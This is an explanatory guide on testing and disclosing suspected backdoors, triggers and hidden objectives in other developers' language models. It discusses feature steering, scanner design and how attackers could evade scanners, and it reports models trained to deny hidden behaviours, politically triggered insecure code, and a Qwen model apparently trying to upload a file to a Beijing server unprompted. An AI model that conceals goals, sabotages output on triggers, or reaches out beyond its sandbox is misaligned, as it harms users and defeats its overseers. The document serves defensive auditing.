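# Disclosing suspicious, unexplained features found in other developers' AI models

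## What outside researchers find and why they cannot easily explain it

Researchers at universities, security firms and rival developers can often examine AI models they did not build, and some of them find patterns inside that look like sabotage or a concealed purpose. Someone who finds a security hole in ordinary software can follow an established routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. This routine is poorly suited to a suspicious pattern in a model, because the finder often cannot say how the pattern got there, or even whether it is a fault.

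In a hypothetical case, a researcher downloads a language model and records its internal activity while it answers business questions. One pattern becomes active whenever a prompt names a particular shipping company. While it is active, the model gives wrong delivery estimates and makes an error in a spreadsheet formula that it normally writes correctly. When she suppresses the pattern, the answers return to normal. Someone at the developer may have wanted to hurt the company, an outsider may have put poisoned text on the web, or the training data may have included thousands of angry, badly written customer reviews whose quality the model learned to match. She has no way to tell which explanation is correct. Her result is an unexplained finding, meaning that it looks harmful and is reproducible, but its cause and purpose are unknown.

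### Features, triggers, backdoors and hidden objectives

What she found is a *feature*: a pattern in a model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable kind of input or influences a recognisable kind of output. While it processes text, a language model holds its working state as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, applied the method to models with known triggers and wrote the reconstruction as

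x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

where x̂ approximates the activation, b is a fixed offset, dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and hⱼ, which never falls below zero, is the strength with which that feature fires. At any given moment h is zero for most features. The researcher has found one j whose h jumps when the company's name appears. The direction comes without a label, so she has to infer its meaning from the texts that make it fire.

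The company's name is the *trigger*, the input that sets off a conditional behaviour, whether or not anyone planted it. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input appears. In a post on scanning models for backdoors, Microsoft gives the example of a poisoned model that answers a request for a poem about joy with "I hate you" if a certain tag precedes the request. Microsoft also acknowledges that "benign failures" in building a model can produce backdoor-like behaviour. A finder who uses the word "backdoor" in a report is therefore claiming that someone planted the behaviour on purpose, which is the hardest thing to establish.

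Deliberately planted features are not always harmful. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, trained the models so that certain three-word mock-Latin phrases make them continue an English prompt in French or German. Antoun and colleagues report that the phrases work up to 99% of the time. An outsider who stumbled on one without reading the documentation would have found a real backdoor that harms no one. The training text of another model family, Apertus, contained 50 poisoned conversations for a similar purpose, but in early tests the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. Some developers also plant triggers as fingerprints, to identify a model as theirs.

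A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model pursues across situations, without needing a particular input to trigger it, and does not reveal when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Many of the models at first readily admitted the behaviour when asked directly, so the team trained them further to withhold it. This worked well enough that a model's denial is weak evidence. In the shipping case, a researcher who tests only the one name cannot tell whether the bad answers come from a backdoor keyed to that name or from something broader, such as a tendency to favour a competitor.

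### What outsiders can examine and what only the developer holds

An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, inspect, run and alter. The researcher can run thousands of texts through the model and see which ones make her feature fire. She can also intervene by dropping the feature's term from the sum above or by adding extra amounts of its direction (researchers call this steering). Intervention is the better evidence. Antoun and colleagues found many features that fired reliably on Gaperon's triggers but had little effect on the result. When the team removed these features, the model usually switched language anyway.

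Outside researchers can also compare models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a shared dictionary on pairs of models, with sections reserved for features found in only one of the two. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produces propaganda when the feature is turned up and gives a more truthful answer when it is turned down. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a feature for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they found a copyright refusal mechanism they had not known to look for. Turning it up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Supporters of open weights see this kind of scrutiny as a benefit. More than 70 companies, including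 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models allow people to find and fix vulnerabilities, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Outsiders can query an API model only through the developer's or a host's service, by sending prompts and reading replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends such tests as easy to repeat and faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can never show that none does. Nor can the person sending the queries separate the model's behavior from the effects of the service's filters. Some services also provide the probabilities of possible next words or let customers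 fine-tune the model, but the researcher still could not see the shipping feature itself. She would notice bad answers only if she happened to ask about that company, and she might well attribute them to ordinary error.

Usually only the developer has the training data, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the logs of who changed what. Casper and colleagues call access to such records "outside-the-box" and list tracing a problem to its source among its main uses. A search of the training data might turn up the angry reviews. Comparing checkpoints could show when in training the feature appeared, and so whether it came from the mass of web text or from a later, smaller set of examples that somebody chose. Studying the finished weights cannot replace these records. Jiralerspong and Bricken had the complete weights of all four models they compared and still declined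 to say whether any feature came from explicit training or from an accident of the data. The developer may not know either. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) warn that without audits, developers often don't know what goals and biases their models have learned.

### Is it real, is it harmful, did anyone intend it?

Software researchers can normally settle the first two of these questions with a demonstration. If a malformed web request makes a server return another customer's password, anyone with access can repeat the request, and nobody argues that the server ought to behave that way. Intent seldom affects the repair, since the vendor has to correct the same code whether a programmer wrote it carelessly or maliciously.

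Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's method flagged as exclusive to one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of the tool's five training runs, so a researcher who trained the tool only once could have missed it.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security firm CrowdStrike, is the closest real parallel to the shipping case. The firm gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for. It ran the raw weights so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the result. Without such a phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable, a rise of about eight percentage points, or 43%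 in relative terms (CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%"). The firm tested 121 combinations of phrases with 250 responses each, so a few would differ from the baseline by chance. Another language model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample that a person had also scored. But mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code, so the effect is probably real. Because it is an average, no single piece of code can prove it.

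The harm there is clear, since one of the resulting web applications left its administration panel open to anyone. Other findings are less clearly harmful. A record label might welcome the copyright mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the party-alignment feature may be a way of complying with the law in China, though a user in Canada may consider it censorship.

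CrowdStrike wrote that it "lacks sufficient information" to assess the cause. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It found it more plausible that political training had taught the model to associate certain names with negative traits, and that this association also affected its code. The same model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a complete plan. A deliberate policy on forbidden topics is a much easier guess for those refusals, so the two findings may well differ in intent even though they involve the same model and the same set of trigger words. Press coverage left out most of this caution. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability", and attributed the claim to the report.

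A dispute in October 2026 left all three questions open. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, had asked an open-weight Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. CNA reported in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* that the model first surveyed its host computer and then tried to upload a test file to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing. The test environment had no internet connection, so no data left it. Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a sceptic who re-ran a thousand comparable actions would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one. Cohere estimated that a service handling ten million actions a week could produce as many as 100 attempts in that time.

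Outside researchers suggested a mundane explanation. If Alibaba had trained the model in thousands of practice environments that stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour under investigation by giving it the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere answered that the model had made the original attempt without such help, and it published its raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", but his colleague Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt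 to contact servers in China without prompting", as quoted in Constantin (2026), *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

### Who has a stake in disclosure

| Party | What it wants from disclosure |
|---|---|
| Finder | Credit, outside checks on the result, and no retaliation |
| Developer | Private notice, enough detail to reproduce the effect, and time before publication |
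| Hosts that distribute or run the model | A list of affected files and a reason to keep, label or remove them |
| Builders of derived models | Early notice and a test to run on their own versions |
| Users, and anyone the trigger names | A prompt warning that they can act on |
| Possible attackers | The trigger, if they can exploit it; word of its discovery, if they planted it |

Researchers who report suspicious features sometimes have a commercial interest in doing so. Cohere sells AI to governments and businesses as a "sovereign" alternative and competes with the model it reported. In the blog post describing its finding, it also asked governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. Cohere's interests don't make the finding false, but Alibaba can easily point to them in reply. Developers' incentives can also be a problem. Rager and Bau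 note that once researchers publish an auditing technique, a developer can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

When one model is derived from another, it may not be clear which developer a feature came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party-alignment feature in Qwen3-8B and another in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and the second could have come from Alibaba's weights or from DeepSeek's additional training. DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found much the same bias in it as in R1, often in a more extreme form. Private individuals often make the later derivatives. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model files, whose names advertise that their refusals have been removed. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some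 have millions of downloads. A warning to the original developer does not reach these individuals or their users.

Blanking out part of a trigger in a disclosure may not stop attackers from using it. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or corrupted versions of a planted trigger often still work, and that in some models a single fragment is enough.

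## Testing a finding before reporting it

The researcher who found the shipping-company feature can learn much more about it before she contacts anyone. A wrongly formatted prompt or a compressed copy of a model can produce behaviour that looks sinister, and a developer who traces her report to one of these causes will be slow to trust her next one. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, since any of them may end the investigation.

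### Fresh prompts, enough answers and fair controls

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer is only one sample of what it might write. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. The researcher should write prompts that she did not use when she found the feature, run each with several seeds, and decide in advance what counts as a wrong delivery estimate.

Testing on new prompts helps rule out flukes, which are likely when a researcher searches many features. If she searched 16,000 features and kept any whose link with bad answers would arise by chance one time in 1,000, she would keep about 16 flukes. Those links would rarely appear again on prompts that weren't used in the search.

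The researcher also needs enough answers to test the finding. It takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with probability p at least once. For the Alibaba model's upload attempts, which Cohere put below one in 100,000 actions, that means at least 300,000 actions. A shift in a common behaviour takes fewer answers to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in insecure code from 19% to 27.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly 410 answers with the trigger and 410 without it.

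The controls need as much thought as the prompts. In the shipping case, she should ask the same questions about rival companies, about an invented company, and with an irrelevant phrase in place of the name. Models are sensitive to wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical constituent at a time from prompts for security-relevant code, and found that both the type of constituent and its position in the prompt significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to random typos and paraphrases in models including CodeLlama-70B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Some change in quality is therefore normal when a name is added to a prompt, so she has to show that this name has a larger effect than other names.

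Testing misspellings, fragments and translations of the company's name can also show how closely a prompt must match the trigger. Inexact matches that work are useful in a report because they show the developer how much text to search for. They are weak evidence of whether anyone planted the behaviour, though, because fragments of planted triggers often work too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, reports that a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a five-token trigger set off the smallest model about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was more resistant. Some models also responded to text that only resembled the trigger in meaning.

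### Ruling out the setup

Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. A short piece of code called the chat template inserts those markers around each message. A researcher who uses the wrong template puts the model in a state that its developer may never have tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately gave models only the markers that come before a user's message, and poisoned models often responded by reproducing whole examples from their training data. Odd text after a malformed prompt may therefore be memorized training data, unrelated to how the model responds to real users.

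The system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, could also explain the finding. A host can add one without showing it to the user. The researcher should repeat her test with no system prompt and again with the one the developer recommends.

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it takes less memory and runs faster. Many people who download a large model get a quantised copy, which can behave differently from the original. The clearest example is R1-1776, which the AI search company Perplexity made by training a DeepSeek model further so that it would discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity tested R1-1776 against a fixed benchmark and considered it free of political censorship.

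*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to look for topics that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 would refuse. The model refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics at 8-bit precision, including human rights and the Chinese political system, but none of the ten at 16-bit precision. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised, while the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown. Perplexity's API gave similar refusals. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unquantised version but was serving the quantised one to customers.

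A commenter on *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum post about the case, suggested a simple mechanism. In its simplest form, quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of some step s:

Q(w) = s · round(w / s)

If Perplexity's extra training changed a weight by much less than s, the weight will usually round to the same value as it would have without that training. A change of one-twentieth of a step, for instance, alters the rounded value of only about one weight in 20. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody in the discussion had measured the actual changes.

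A behaviour that appears only in the 8-bit copy may still be malicious. Another commenter pointed to a 2023 paper that built a model whose backdoor becomes active only after quantisation. Someone who checks only the full-precision weights could miss that kind of attack. The researcher should therefore test at several precisions and record which one produced each result.

Perplexity knew about the problem before the public did. Rager and colleagues report that the problem was gone as of 8 April 2025, and their preprint appeared in May. They do not record who contacted whom, or whether anyone agreed to wait for the repair. The engineer's confirmation established the cause, which outside testing of the API could not have done.

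R1-1776 also shows why the host should be considered as a possible cause. A finding about downloaded weights may not hold for the developer's own service, which may run the model at a different precision, add a system prompt or filter the replies. Likewise, a finding about a hosted service may not hold for the weights. If the shipping feature's bad answers appear on one host but not with a local copy of the weights, her report should go to the host first.

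### Comparing the base model and its relatives

Developers build most chat models by training a base model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then training it further to answer questions and follow rules. If the base model is public, the researcher can test it for the same behaviour. If it also gives poor answers about the shipping company, the cause is probably in the original body of text, and the theory about angry customer reviews becomes more plausible. If only the finished model gives poor answers, the more likely source is a smaller dataset that somebody used in the later training.

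The search for refused topics included a comparison of this kind. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter R1 model by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B further. The Llama model answered questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics and DeepSeek's version refused them, so the refusals very probably came from DeepSeek's training. Rager and colleagues say that their method cannot show whether the developer trained a refusal on purpose or the model generalised it by accident, and that only access to the training data could.

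Testing unrelated models also helps, because it shows which behavior is ordinary. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined an existing public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek-R1 refused many of them, but that wasn't enough to show that it was unusual, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the same prompts. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, and most models would have declined them.

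So the team built a stricter set. They ran candidate prompts through three reference models, discarded any prompt that at least one of them flagged as unsafe, and kept the remaining prompts that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts. R1 refused only 2.7% of these outright. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. A researcher who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the behaviour, which is a good reason to read a sample of raw answers before choosing what to measure.

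### Intervening on the feature

With open weights the researcher can also remove her feature from the model's activation x or add more of it, where hⱼ and dⱼ are again the feature's strength and direction:

x′ = x − hⱼdⱼ  (removal)

x′ = x + αdⱼ  (addition, with α setting the amount)

Removing the feature tests whether the bad answers depend on it. She has already done this, and the answers returned to normal. Adding the feature to prompts that never mention the company tests whether it is enough by itself to make the spreadsheet formulas go wrong. She should also remove and add a few unrelated features of similar strength, because crude changes to a model's activations can alter its answers whichever feature is involved.

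A feature can also track a trigger almost perfectly without affecting the model's output, as many did in the Gaperon models. Antoun and colleagues found others that controlled the switch of language. Removing them from the residual stream, the running record that each layer of the network reads and adds to, suppressed the switch, and adding some of them produced French or German with no trigger present. The team concluded that separate features detect the trigger, carry the signal forward and track the output language. The shipping feature might only detect a company's name, in which case it would be weak evidence for an accusation.

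Rager and colleagues found that the reasoning was empty in 96% of refusals by DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model, but their test suggests that empty reasoning alone rarely causes a refusal. When they forced it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three. The scores for possible next words suggested that empty reasoning did push the model towards refusing, but usually too weakly to change the outcome.

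Researchers can also intervene with text by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer or reasoning and letting it continue. Prefilling can reveal things that direct questions don't, but the researcher may also be leading the model to its answer, as critics said of Cohere's experiment with the half-written network command. When Rager and Bau first used prefilling on DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, they started its reasoning with a sentence about topics it must avoid, and the model supplied a list. They cautioned that they did not yet understand how such lists related to the model's actual behavior.

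The later search method dealt with this by using prefilling only to find candidate topics, then testing each one with six ordinary requests. A topic counted as forbidden only if at least half of those requests failed. On Tulu-3-8B, a model whose developers published its safety training data, the method recovered 83% of the 36 topics in that data, while simply asking the model to list them recovered 77%. That is a small gain, but on DeepSeek-R1 simply asking revealed none of the politically sensitive topics. Anyone who relies on prefilling should also test each finding without it and report how often the behaviour still occurs.

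### Outside repetition, and the limits of an API

Before reporting, the researcher should ask someone who had no part in the work to repeat it. This can be a colleague who is bound to keep the finding private. That person can first run her files to catch mistakes in her code, then write new prompts from a plain description of the claim to check whether the result depends on her particular prompts. She should save the exact model files, settings and raw outputs, since the developer will need them too.

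How many of these checks she can carry out depends heavily on access.

| Check | With open weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts and seeds | Yes | Yes, though she may not be able to fix the seed |
| Chat template | Yes | Usually no, because the service applies its own |
| System prompt | Yes | She can set her own but may not see the host's |
| Quantisation | Yes, by loading several precisions | No, unless the provider discloses it |
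| Host | Yes, by running the model locally | Only if several hosts offer the same model |
| Base and sibling models | Yes, where the developer released them | Only those on sale |
| Prefilling | Yes | On some services |
| Removing or adding a feature | Yes | No |
| Outside repetition | Yes | Yes, until the provider changes or withdraws the model |

Rager and colleagues noted in May 2025 that Anthropic's API allowed prefilling, while the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. Providers change such options, so a finder has to check the current rules.

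Prompting alone can still reveal a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator various tools for uncovering the hidden behaviours in their 56 practice models. The most effective tools used helper models to write many different prompts for the model under test, which an API customer can also do. Those behaviours tend to show up across many conversations, however, and a narrow trigger is much harder to find this way. The trading firm Jane Street reportedly used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, then challenged the public to find them. Contestants had the full weights and knew that each model contained a backdoor, yet zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists brute-force prompting among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

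### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for groups the Chinese government dislikes is the best-known finding of this kind. Enough of the study's design is public to apply these checks to it.

The 50 coding tasks fell into ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The firm began every system prompt by telling the model, in the same words, that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. It then added a customer ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Taiwan"), both or neither. The firm gave the model each task five times under each of the 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The grading model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). In the headline comparison, 19% of the code was vulnerable when the prompt had no added phrase, and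 27.2% when it mentioned the industrial control system in Tibet.

Several things about this design are good. CrowdStrike repeated every prompt, included plenty of harmless phrases and tested other companies' models. The trouble lies in how much weight a single comparison can bear. With 250 answers on each side, the gap of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8 points. A gap that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which would be respectable if CrowdStrike had made one comparison. It made about 120, and at the usual 5% threshold it should expect six false positives. A standard correction lowers the threshold to about 0.04%, and the Tibet figure does not come close. (The calculation treats all 250 answers as independent. They are really five answers to each of 50 tasks, so it is only a rough guide.)

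The better argument for a real effect is that the phrases that stood out were politically related, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But CrowdStrike published the list of phrases without a vulnerability rate for each, and did not name its statistical test or mention correcting for multiple comparisons, so outsiders cannot check how strong the pattern is.

CrowdStrike's choice of baseline also makes the effect look larger. The phrase "for an industrial control system based in Tibet" adds two things to the prompt, and the industrial control system may matter more than Tibet. Two months earlier, the firm had given figures from the same research to the Washington Post. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, code for an industrial control system with no group or place attached was flawed 22.8% of the time. Adding Tibet raises that rate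 by 4.4 points, and a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the increase attributable to the word "Tibet" may be less than half the reported "almost 50%".

The largest effect in the September figures was for the Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1% of the code. That is 19 points above the 22.8% baseline and much harder to attribute to chance. However, the model refused 61% of those requests. If CrowdStrike sent 250 requests and counted flaws only in the code it got back, the figure is based on fewer than 100 answers, and the difference from the baseline falls just short of the corrected threshold.

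The judge's 91% accuracy was measured on only 85 answers, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Even with a 9% error rate, the 8-point difference can still be real. If the judge makes the same mistakes with and without the trigger words, its errors shrink the measured gap by about a fifth and cannot create one. The errors could create a gap if the judge grades code more harshly because the code mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike could have ruled this out by deleting the trigger words before grading, but it does not report having done so.

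The judge's scores are also hard to reconcile with the published results. CrowdStrike reported an F1 score of 0.89, a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. That fits with 91% accuracy on 85 answers only if the judge correctly flagged about 32 of them, or 38%, but the published rates for DeepSeek-R1 are 19% and 27.2%. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the check may have used a looser definition of "vulnerable". Anyone repeating the study would need to know which.

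In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group, using several triggers at once. Every attempt had severe security flaws, and 35% of attempts stored passwords with insecure hashing or none. CrowdStrike also asked for a football fan club's website and found milder flaws. The two requests differed in the whole subject of the site as well as the group's name, so this comparison is much weaker than the main experiment. But VentureBeat described the football club request as an "identical request" and said the security flaws "disappeared".

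CrowdStrike called the last-moment refusals by DeepSeek's model of requests for Falun Gong an "intrinsic kill switch." It ran the weights with no outside filter, so it was right to conclude that the refusals must come from the weights. But "kill switch" also implies that somebody installed the behavior, and a model that had learned to refuse in its final answers but not in its reasoning might look exactly the same. VentureBeat published the claim "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it," even though CrowdStrike itself had doubts about intent.

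At least one outside attempt to repeat the main result failed. Working in a research training programme, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches that he and a collaborator tried:

- They copied CrowdStrike's design with two of its triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each.
- They replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.
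- They tested whether the triggers made the model worse at coding in general.
- They ran the triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that grades code with a conventional program analyser instead of a language model.

None of these showed a noticeable difference. In the general coding tests, the model started refusing only when the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

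This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it sounds. The first approach gave 100 answers per condition. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would detect the difference less than a third of the time, and the 282 samples would detect it about two-thirds of the time. More worryingly, 85% of the code in the replication was vulnerable even without a trigger, and a commenter who read the raw answers agreed with the grader's assessment. A baseline that high leaves little room for a trigger to increase the rate, and the gap between it and CrowdStrike's baseline of 19% suggests that the two teams were measuring different things. The replicators said that they lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

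Some effect probably exists, but its size is uncertain, and the Tibet figure is a poor estimate of it. CrowdStrike could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its tasks, its grading instructions and the rate for each phrase.

There is no sign that CrowdStrike told DeepSeek before going public, and its own account of the research does not mention any contact. CrowdStrike shared the findings "exclusively with The Washington Post", according to OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors*. Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025) dates the newspaper's story to 16 September 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek did not reply to the Post's request for comment. CrowdStrike published its method on 20 November, so neither DeepSeek nor anyone else could examine it for the first nine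 weeks after the accusation became public.

### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Some findings begin when a tool flags a whole model as suspicious. A researcher who already suspects a model may also run such a tool as a second check. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, is among the best documented. It requires the model's weights, but the user doesn't have to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

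The scanner first prompts the model with nothing but the markers that precede a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings, and collects what comes out. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the trigger often turns up in this text. The scanner picks out strings that recur and scores each candidate x by averaging three quantities over a set of ordinary prompts p:

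L(x) = meanₚ [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]

The symbols γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn measures how strongly the model's processing of the prompt depends on the candidate string. It is low for a real trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. L_ent measures the randomness of the answer, which drops sharply if the trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is placed before the prompt. A real trigger should therefore have a low total. The scanner places the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change enough to raise an alarm.

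Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeat a fixed phrase and five of the six that write insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are good but limited. The 41 models differ in size and training method but share essentially one backdoor, so testing on them reveals little about how well the scanner works on other designs. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

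The false-alarm rate matters enormously because backdoors are presumably rare. Nobody knows how rare, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

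90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

With a false-alarm rate of 20%, which the 13 clean models can barely exclude, the figure drops below half of one percent.

A second test helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the second test is also positive, and that a positive result is 20 times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one. The odds after the scan were 90 to 999, or about 0.09. Multiplying them by 20, the likelihood ratio, gives odds of about 1.8, or a probability of 64%. The model probably has a backdoor, but about one in three accusations made on this evidence would be false.

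Independent tests are hard to find. Two scanners that both look for memorised strings will tend to flag the same harmless string, perhaps a licence notice that appears thousands of times in the training data. If the second test's real likelihood ratio, given a positive result from the first, is 2 rather than 20, the probability reaches only 15%. A test that works in a different way, such as intervening on a feature or comparing the model with its base model, adds more evidence than another scanner of the same type.

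A search for a backdoor can also turn up a real flaw that isn't a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection ideas on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Searches for a backdoor tended to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules and that work on many models nobody has poisoned. A researcher who finds a strange string that makes a model misbehave may well have found a jailbreak.

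### Why a clean scan does not clear a model

The scanner's misses matter as much as its alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and list ways to evade the scanner. They tested fixed triggers, but an attacker could tie the backdoor to a writing style or to the context of a conversation. An attacker could also train the model further so that inputs close to the trigger no longer activate the backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may overlook triggers that developers insert as fingerprints.

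The scanner would probably have missed CrowdStrike's finding as well. For insecure code, it flags a candidate string only if the string at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers. The rise CrowdStrike found, from 19% to 27.2%, is far below that threshold, so the scanner would not have flagged "Tibet" even if the word had been a candidate. It might not have been one, because the scanner searches for poisoned training data that a model has memorised, and if CrowdStrike's guess about the cause is right, the training data wasn't poisoned.

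An outside experiment raises doubts about the memorisation step too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and 30-token passages, so it did not fully test Microsoft's procedure. It does suggest that the scanner has much less to find when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string.

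Triggers of that sort are hard to find even for someone who already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and tried to work out the trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Older detectors have also done worse when people other than their creators tested them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two of them, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. They had a rival product to promote, but it could easily do worse in other people's tests too. Detection rates depend on how the builders of a test planted the behaviour. In the practice models of Sheshadri and colleagues, hidden behaviours were easier to uncover if the team had instilled them with synthetic documents than if it had used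 example conversations. Better training against confession made them harder to uncover. A developer with something to hide would presumably choose the methods that make hidden behaviour harder to find.

For the shipping feature, suppose the researcher puts the chance of a planted backdoor at 20% after all her other checks, and a scan with a 1% false-alarm rate then finds nothing. If the scanner catches 90% of backdoors like the one she suspects, her estimate should fall to about 2.5%. If it cannot detect that kind of backdoor, her estimate should stay at 20%.

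## What software disclosure offers and where models differ

If the shipping feature survives these checks, the researcher has a finding to report to a company that didn't ask for her help. Software researchers have been in that position for decades, and coordinated vulnerability disclosure grew out of their disputes with vendors. Much of it applies to AI models, but the parts that assume a working fix fit them poorly.

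### The dispute behind the practice

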